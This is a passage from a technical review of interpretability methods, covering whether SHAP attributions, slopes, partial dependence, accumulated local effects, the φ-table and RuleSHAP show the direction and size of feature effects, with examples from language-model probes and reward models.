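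If this is right, the study was a harsh test of SHAP as people normally use it. Global importance is usually the average of the absolute attributions, but this score averages the signed attributions and then takes the absolute value, so it multiplies each feature's weight and spread by a random factor. The usual bar chart might have ranked the effects better. One could easily check this explanation by drawing a new background sample and counting how many signs change. The ten repeated draws don't settle the question because they varied the features but not the background.

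### One sentence at a time

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the average with attributions for individual sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they ablated, one at a time, the 20 features with the largest attributions in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averages, then correlated the effects with both sets of scores.

The attributions for the sentence itself did much better in the first comparison, but they had an unfair advantage because they reflect which features are active. Many features with large averages are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The second comparison in the table therefore includes only active features.

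| Probe | Features compared | Measure | Attributions for the sentence | Average attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | size | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | all | direction | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | active only | size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | active only | direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural | all | size | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural | all | direction | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural | active only | size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
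| Neural | active only | direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Among active features, the advantage on size disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural one, but the advantage on direction remained for both. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that averaging destroys information about direction that the individual attributions contain.

For the linear probe, that information probably comes from the signs of the weights. About 87 per cent of feature activations are zero, so the mean of a feature is low and an active feature usually lies above it. Restricting the test to active features therefore mostly restores those signs. Even so, the correlation was only 0.14, too weak to show which way a particular feature acts.

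All 100 sentences shared one set of averages, computed from one background sample, so an unlucky sample would affect them all in the same way. This could explain why the correlations for the averages are negative and look worse than chance. The very small p-values for the difference between the two scores do not account for this possibility.

### Words added and words removed

Nobody knows in advance which features ought to matter in a natural sentence, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits that should push the model in a known direction. They deleted the only emotional word from a review or added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to a neutral one. The language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved the expected way in 77 per cent of the deletions and 70 per cent of the additions.

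Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested whether features whose activation had changed received higher scores than randomly chosen ones. They measured the chance that a changed feature outscores an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. After additions, SHAP reached 0.79 and the probe weights 0.61. After deletions, SHAP reached 0.52 and the weights 0.50. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features, and they warn that attributions are better at detecting a feature's presence than its absence.

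The two edits also fall in different places. The probe reads the features at the end of the sentence, which is right beside an added clause but may be far from a deleted word. The average attributions, which are the same for every sentence, scored 0.79 on additions too. The success therefore can't depend on information about the particular sentence, and it may only show that features with large averages are often the ones that change. The test concerns which features are involved, so it is not evidence that SHAP gets their direction right.

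### Slopes of the language model itself

The attributions in that study explain the probe, but the interventions act on the language model, so even a perfect account of the probe could miss what the language model does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoided this problem by calculating the slopes of the language model's own output. They studied GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2 on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums, but did not test SHAP.

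In one example, Gemma gave a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical importance method ranked first made almost no difference. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The model's slopes predicted both results closely.

Across the four models, slopes gave the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect. Linear probes predicted the right sign for only 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. A probe that reads only the last word predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the sentence, even though removing the feature there can still change the output.

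These figures seem to contradict the correlation of 0.41 between probe weights and direction in the sentiment study, but the two studies used different kinds of probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed fitted one probe to all the features at once and steered at the position the probe read. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each feature and ablated that feature throughout the text. A regression on one feature also picks up the influence of anything correlated with it. In their simplest example, two inputs always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first input predicts that raising it by one unit will raise the output by one, but raising it alone doesn't change the output.

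The slope-based prediction for ablating a feature is the feature's activation times the slope, with the sign reversed because ablation removes the activation. This is input times gradient with a baseline of zero. The activations of these features are never negative, so multiplying by them cannot reverse the slope's sign. When the baseline is the mean, as in the sentiment study, the multiplier is the activation minus the mean, which can be negative and so can reverse the sign.

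The slopes stayed accurate for fairly large interventions. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the slope had the right sign in nearly every case. At five times that amount, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

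## What should be reported to show direction and size?

Analysts should report a measure of slope with an importance ranking. If they already have attributions, they can estimate slope from them with almost no extra computation, but methods that measure how the model's output changes with each feature are more reliable.

### Fitting a line to the attributions

The cheapest remedy is to plot each feature's attributions against its values and fit a straight line. The correlation $r_i$ shows which way the points slope and how closely they follow the line. The slope of the line is

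$$b_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}=r_i\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\phi_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(x_i)}.$$

In a linear model, the interventional attributions lie exactly on a line, so $b_i$ equals the coefficient $\beta_i$ and $r_i$ is +1 or −1.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, report both numbers alongside the usual importance. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. For pairs of answers, they measured how reliably a reward model picked the one the user had preferred, both when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. They then trained a small neural network to predict this reliability from differences between the two answers, and explained the network with SHAP. Two of the features were:

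| Feature | Pairs | Mean absolute attribution | $r$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User margin | in training data | 0.35 | +0.98 | +0.45 |
| User margin | held out | 0.11 | +0.96 | +0.14 |
| Moderation flag | in training data | 0.00 | +0.99 | +0.21 |

The user margin is the gap between the user's ratings of the two answers. Its correlations are nearly identical for the two kinds of pair, but its slope is three times as steep for pairs in the training data, so $r$ alone would not have shown the difference in size. The moderation flag, which marks answers that break a content policy, differs between the two answers in only 0.57 per cent of pairs. Its importance therefore rounds to zero, and it would appear at the bottom of a bar chart even though its slope is substantial.

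Verhoeven and colleagues describe $b$ as the expected rise in the attribution per unit rise in the feature, but their printed formula relates the attributions to the predictions instead. Their reported values, many of them negative, fit the description better than the printed formula, so the formula above is the one to use when copying the method.

If the features are independent, the line is informative even for a nonlinear model. The parts of an attribution that come from interactions are uncorrelated with the feature, so $b_i$ equals the slope from regressing the model's output on that feature. If the features are also normally distributed, $b_i$ equals the model's average slope with respect to that feature.

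The direction of an effect can differ between people even when the correlation is near 1. Suppose that in the earlier drug example, where the output is the dose $x_1$ times the patient's responsiveness $x_2$, responsiveness is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 3. The average slope of the dose and $b_1$ are then both 3, and the correlation is 0.89. But $x_2$ is negative for about 16 per cent of patients, so a higher dose lowers the output for them.

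If the attributions are conditional, correlated features can make the line misleading for everyone. In the house-price model, the slope for rooms is −0.2, but the conditional attributions give $r=+0.98$ and $b=+0.26$. Verhoeven and colleagues used conditional attributions, so their slopes partly reflect associations between features.

A report should include the plot along with the two numbers, $r$ and $b$. For the model $x^2$ with a symmetric feature, both numbers are zero, and only the plot shows that the feature has a strong curved effect rather than no effect.

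### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Users who want a slope for a single case can divide the attribution by the feature's distance from its mean:

$$\frac{\phi_i}{x_i-\mu_i}.$$

In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its mean recovers the fitted coefficient exactly, but that coefficient may differ from the true one. If the model has learned the wrong direction for a feature, this ratio always has the wrong sign. For a symmetric feature, the undivided attribution still has the true sign by accident in about half of cases, because its sign reverses when the feature is below its mean.

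For curved effects, the ratio can misstate even the fitted model's slope, as it does in the earlier model $x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1:

| $x$ | Attribution | Attribution divided by distance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.99 | −9.9 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | +1.5 | +4 |

The ratio is the slope of a straight line from the point of average input and average output, here (0, 1), to the case being explained. The curve does not pass through (0, 1), since its output at $x=0$ is 0. The line to the case at $x=0.5$ therefore slopes down, although the curve is rising there. The ratio has the wrong sign whenever $x$ is within one unit of the mean. If $x$ is normally distributed, that is 68 per cent of cases, while the uncorrected attribution has the wrong sign in only 50 per cent.

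The ratio is also unstable near the mean, even for a linear model. If the software's approximation of the Shapley value is off by 0.1 and the feature is 0.05 from its mean, the estimated slope is off by 2. Averaging the ratios over many cases doesn't solve this, because a few cases near the mean can dominate the average. The fitted line's slope is safer because it averages the ratios weighted by squared distance from the mean, so cases near the mean have very little influence.

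Interactions cause a further error. In the drug model, the dose has a ratio of +1 for a patient with $x_2=-1$, although a higher dose lowers that patient's output.

### Changing the feature and running the model again

Anyone who can run the model can measure its slopes without attributions. For a step of size $h$, the slope at a given case is approximately

$$\frac{f(x\text{ with }x_i+h)-f(x)}{h}.$$

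A neural network's exact derivative can replace this estimate, but a tree ensemble needs a finite step, and the result depends on the step's size. Suppose a tree outputs 0 for ages below 50 and 10 for ages 50 and above. The derivative is zero at every age except 50. For a person aged 45, a one-year step gives a slope of 0 and a ten-year step gives a slope of 1 per year, so a single slope from a tree means little unless the step is stated.

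The average slope is less sensitive to the step size. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a one-year step moves 1 per cent of people across the threshold and changes their output by 10, so the average slope is 0.1 per year. A ten-year step moves 10 per cent of people across, and the average is again 0.1. The two averages can differ when the data are unevenly spread, so it is worth trying more than one step size.

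An average slope can hide positive and negative effects that cancel, so it should be reported with the share of cases in which the slope is positive. In the drug model, the average slope is 3 and the slope is positive for 84 per cent of patients. The slope can also be averaged separately over different parts of the feature's range. For the model $x^2$ with a standard normal feature, the average slope is 0 overall, but about −1.6 below the feature's mean and +1.6 above it.

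Measuring slopes usually takes little computation. For 1,000 cases and ten features, it requires 11,000 model runs, one for each original case and one for each change to a feature. The slopes show the direction and size of the fitted model's response, including interactions. But changing one feature by a large amount can create an unrealistic input, such as a house with ten rooms and the floor area of a studio flat. Interventional attributions have the same problem.

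### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A slope describes one point, while many readers want to know how the output changes over a feature's whole range. Two kinds of curve show this. Partial dependence sets the feature to a value $z$ in every case and averages the model's output:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z,X_{-i})\bigr],$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for the other features. Minus the baseline, this is what the feature adds to the expected output when it comes first in Shapley's ordering. If the model has no interactions, the curve therefore matches the plot of interventional attributions against feature values.

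Accumulated local effects add up slopes instead:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_i(z)=\int_{z_0}^{z}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\middle|\,X_i=t\right]dt-C.$$

At each value $t$, the method averages the slope only over cases whose feature value is close to $t$. The integral starts at the lowest value, $z_0$, and the constant $C$ gives the curve a mean of zero. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes the calculation for models without derivatives. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals and, for each case in an interval, measures how much the output changes when the feature moves from the lower edge to the upper edge. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

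A model that outputs $x_1x_2$ and a data set of four cases show the difference. Two cases have $x_1$ between 0 and 1, with $x_2$ equal to 0.2 and 0.6. The other two have $x_1$ between 1 and 2, with $x_2$ equal to 1.0 and 1.4. Moving $x_1$ across the first interval raises the output by an average of 0.4, and moving it across the second raises it by 1.2. Partial dependence uses all four cases at every point, and their average $x_2$ is 0.8. Before centring, the curves are:

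| $x_1$ | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Partial dependence shows a constant slope of 0.8. Accumulated local effects correctly show that, for the cases in the data, the output responds weakly at low values of $x_1$ and strongly at high ones. Partial dependence misses this because it combines low values of $x_1$ with high values of $x_2$, which never occur together in the data.

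*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives this kind of extrapolation and the amount of computation as the two main reasons to avoid partial dependence. With 1,000 cases and a 20-point curve, partial dependence needs 20,000 model runs, while accumulated local effects need 2,000 because they run the model on each case only at the two edges of its interval.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) advises using partial dependence only when the inputs are independent. This rule is safe but stricter than necessary. In the house-price model, both curves for rooms are straight lines with the correct slope of −0.2, even though the correlation is 0.8. Correlation is a problem when the model also contains interactions or behaves erratically outside the data, and an analyst can seldom rule out either for a flexible model.

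The wage study *TWICE* (2026) used both partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects because firm size, productivity and capital intensity tend to rise together. The partial dependence plots showed predicted wages falling with firm size, while the accumulated local effects showed them rising strongly with revenue per worker. The study concludes that the negative slope for firm size reflects how size and productivity vary together, rather than a general property of better firms. That is plausible, but a direct test would need a plot of accumulated local effects for firm size, and the study includes them only for tenure, revenue per worker and age.

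Either curve can also describe outputs other than ordinary predictions. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025) applies accumulated local effects to the estimated effect of a coupon, to find out whose spending the coupon changes most. The curve shows how this causal estimate varies with a personal characteristic, but not what would happen if the characteristic changed.

Accumulated local effects are particularly sensitive to sample size, according to *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026), which separates errors caused by the model from those caused by estimating the curve. The estimate for each interval of the variable's range uses only the cases inside it, so narrow intervals give noisy averages. Cross-validation trains several models, each on a different part of the data. If the models overfit, averaging their curves is a promising way to reduce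 the errors caused by the model.

Both curves are averages, so they can hide interactions. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with means of 0, both curves for $x_1$ are flat. Drawing a separate line for each case reveals the interaction, because some lines rise and others fall. Analysts call these lines individual conditional expectation curves, and their average is the partial dependence curve.

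### Regressing the model's output on the important features

Many readers want one signed number per feature next to the ranking, in the form of a regression table. Kim and colleagues designed the φ-table for this purpose:

1. Compute SHAP attributions on a sample of cases and rank the features by mean absolute attribution.
2. Keep the top $k$ features.
3. Rescale those features and the model's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
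4. Fit a linear regression of the model's output, not the real outcome, on the selected features.
5. Report each feature's importance, coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value.
6. Report how well the regression fits, and how stable the coefficients are.

The fit is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces. To measure stability, the analyst redraws the sample many times with replacement and fits the regression again. If $\hat\beta$ is the original list of coefficients and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ is the list from redraw $b$, the relative change and the stability score are

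$$D^{(b)}=\frac{\lVert\hat\beta^{(b)}-\hat\beta\rVert}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert},\qquad \text{stability}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{1+D^{(b)}},$$

where $B$ is the number of redraws and the double bars denote the length of a vector. A score of 1 means that the coefficients never change, and 0.5 corresponds to changes as large as the coefficients themselves.

Kim and colleagues tested the table with random forests on seven public data sets. In one experiment they kept the real features but generated the outcomes from a known function with linear, curved and interacting parts. In later ones they used the real outcomes. Four of the data sets show the range of results:

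| Data set | Correct signs | Intervals containing the reference | Fit, generated outcomes | Fit, real outcomes | Stability, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Power plant output | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California house prices | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

For airfoil noise, every sign in the table was correct in all 30 repetitions. For California house prices, a quarter of the signs were wrong, and the intervals contained the reference coefficient only 75 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent for the other six data sets. The regression's fit on held-out cases had a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.96 across repetitions, so in some repetitions it must have predicted the forest's output worse than a constant would have.

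These scores compare the coefficients from part of the data with those from the same regression on the full data set. They measure how well a sample recovers the best linear summary of the model, so a sign can count as correct even if the model's slope differs for most cases. In the power plant results with generated outcomes, for example, nearly all the signs matched the reference, even though the regression reproduced only 7 per cent of the variation in the forest's output.

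A good fit does not guarantee stable coefficients either. With real outcomes, the regression fitted the California forest better than the airfoil forest, but its coefficients for California were much less stable. Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen when features are correlated. If the output is $x_1+x_2$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the fit is perfect, but a small disturbance that favours one feature over the other changes the coefficients by $1/(1-\rho)$ times as much, or 100 times at a correlation of 0.99. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in the California data because the state runs from north-west to south-east, and this correlation may explain some of the instability.

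The choice of $k$ can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model outputs $x_1-0.9(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, where all four features have the same spread and $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. $x_1$ ranks first by interventional importance, so it would be the only feature in a one-row table. Its coefficient before rescaling would be 1 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = −1.16, because it would include part of the effects of the three omitted features. The coefficient would be +1 if the table included all four features. Analysts should check whether the signs change when they add more features.

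The intervals do not account for feature selection in the second step or for errors in the fitted model. If the forest learned the wrong direction for an effect, the table can still show that effect with a narrow interval.

### Adding uncertainty to the attributions

To include the model's uncertainty, an analyst needs a range of plausible models instead of one. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, propose a method called RuleSHAP. It takes yes-or-no rules from a random forest, such as "older than 50 and female", and adds them to a linear regression to capture curves and interactions. A Bayesian regression then produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, with most of the unnecessary coefficients close to zero. Each set is a complete model with its own Shapley attributions, and the spread of these attributions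 gives a 95 per cent credible interval for every feature and every person.

Using the same data to choose the rules and estimate their coefficients would make the intervals too narrow. RuleSHAP reduces this problem by growing the forest on artificial outcomes, drawn at random around the predictions of an earlier forest. It also fits the forest only to what the linear terms leave unexplained, so that rules do not replace linear effects.

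Spadaccini and colleagues compared RuleSHAP with two other Bayesian methods in simulations where noise made up about 80 per cent of the variation in the outcome. RuleSHAP was the least likely to give irrelevant features significant attributions and the most likely to give them to relevant features. In small samples, however, it was conservative enough to miss a feature whose effect was purely curved.

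Spadaccini and colleagues also fitted the method to health data from 10,000 people in the Netherlands, adding four columns of random numbers as a test. None of the random columns received a significant attribution. Blood pressure rose with age and body mass index, as other studies have found. But smoking appeared to go with lower blood pressure, which may reflect a measurement error specific to smokers. Higher glucose also went with lower cholesterol, perhaps because the analysis did not account for diabetes treatment. Credible intervals do not correct for such problems, and the researchers warn against reading the results causally.

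According to RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a notice of Fokkema's keynote at a data analysis conference in September 2026, the method makes it possible to use Shapley values for scientific inference. It supports inference about attributions, but not directly about slopes. If the effect is linear and the coefficient lies between 0.2 and 0.6, a person five units below the mean has an attribution between −3 and −1, which is significantly negative although the slope is clearly positive. A person exactly at the mean has an attribution of 0, with no uncertainty. To get an interval for the slope, an analyst could use the same set of plausible models, raise the feature by one unit in each, record the change in output, and report the middle 95 per cent of the changes.

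RuleSHAP is also slow. On a computing cluster, one fit took about 40 minutes for 300 people, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000, although Spadaccini and colleagues drew more sets of coefficients than most applications need.

### Matching the quantity to the question

The right quantity depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Reader's question | What to report | Check to run |
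|---|---|---|
| Which features matter to the model? | Mean absolute attribution, with the value function and background sample | Compare the rankings of several equally accurate models |
| Why did this case get this prediction? | Signed attributions, with the baseline and each feature's value and mean | Recalculate with another reasonable baseline |
| Which way does the output move, and by how much? | Average slope with its units and step size, the share of cases with a positive slope, and a curve of accumulated local effects | Change the feature in real cases and run the model again, with small and large steps |
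| What would happen if we intervened? | A causal effect from an experiment or a causal analysis | Look for unmeasured common causes and for controls that create false associations |
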